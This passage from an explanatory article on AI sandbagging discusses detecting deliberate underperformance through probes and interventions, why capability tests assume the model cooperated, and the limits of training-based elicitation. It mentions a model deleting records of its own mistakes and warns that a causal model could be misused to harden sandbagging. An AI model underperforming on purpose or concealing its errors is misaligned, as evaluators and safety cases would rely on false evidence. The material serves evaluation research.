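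Researchers can combine probes with interventions that change the suspected mechanism, then check whether performance recovers. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) proposes using a causal model to guide such interventions, but warns that a bad actor could use the causal model to make sandbagging more resistant to intervention.

### Verifying capabilities and verifying motivations

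Capabilities are easier to verify than motivations when the aim is to show that a model can do something, because tests of capability have right answers and a few successes may be enough. But a developer who argues from failed tests that a model can't help make a weapon must assume that the model tried, which is a claim about its motivation. Mahran makes the same point about safety cases, the structured arguments developers give for a system's safety. A safety case that relies only on behavioral tests to show that an ability is absent must assume that the model cooperated.

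Evidence about motivations is also one-sided. A transcript of a model deleting records of its own mistakes is good evidence that it will sometimes do this, but a thousand transcripts without such behaviour don't show that it never would.

Training, however, makes capabilities easier to measure than willingness. An evaluator who trains a model to do its best may learn roughly what the original could do, because a little training usually adds little skill. The same method works poorly for willingness, because training a model to comply changes how willing it is.

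This advantage requires access to the model's weights and good examples of the task. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* points out that nobody may be able to write a good demonstration for open-ended work such as research. Evaluators who can recognize good results could reward them during training instead. Otherwise, they would have to train the model on tasks they can grade and hope the improvement carries over to other tasks, which did not happen with Oak.
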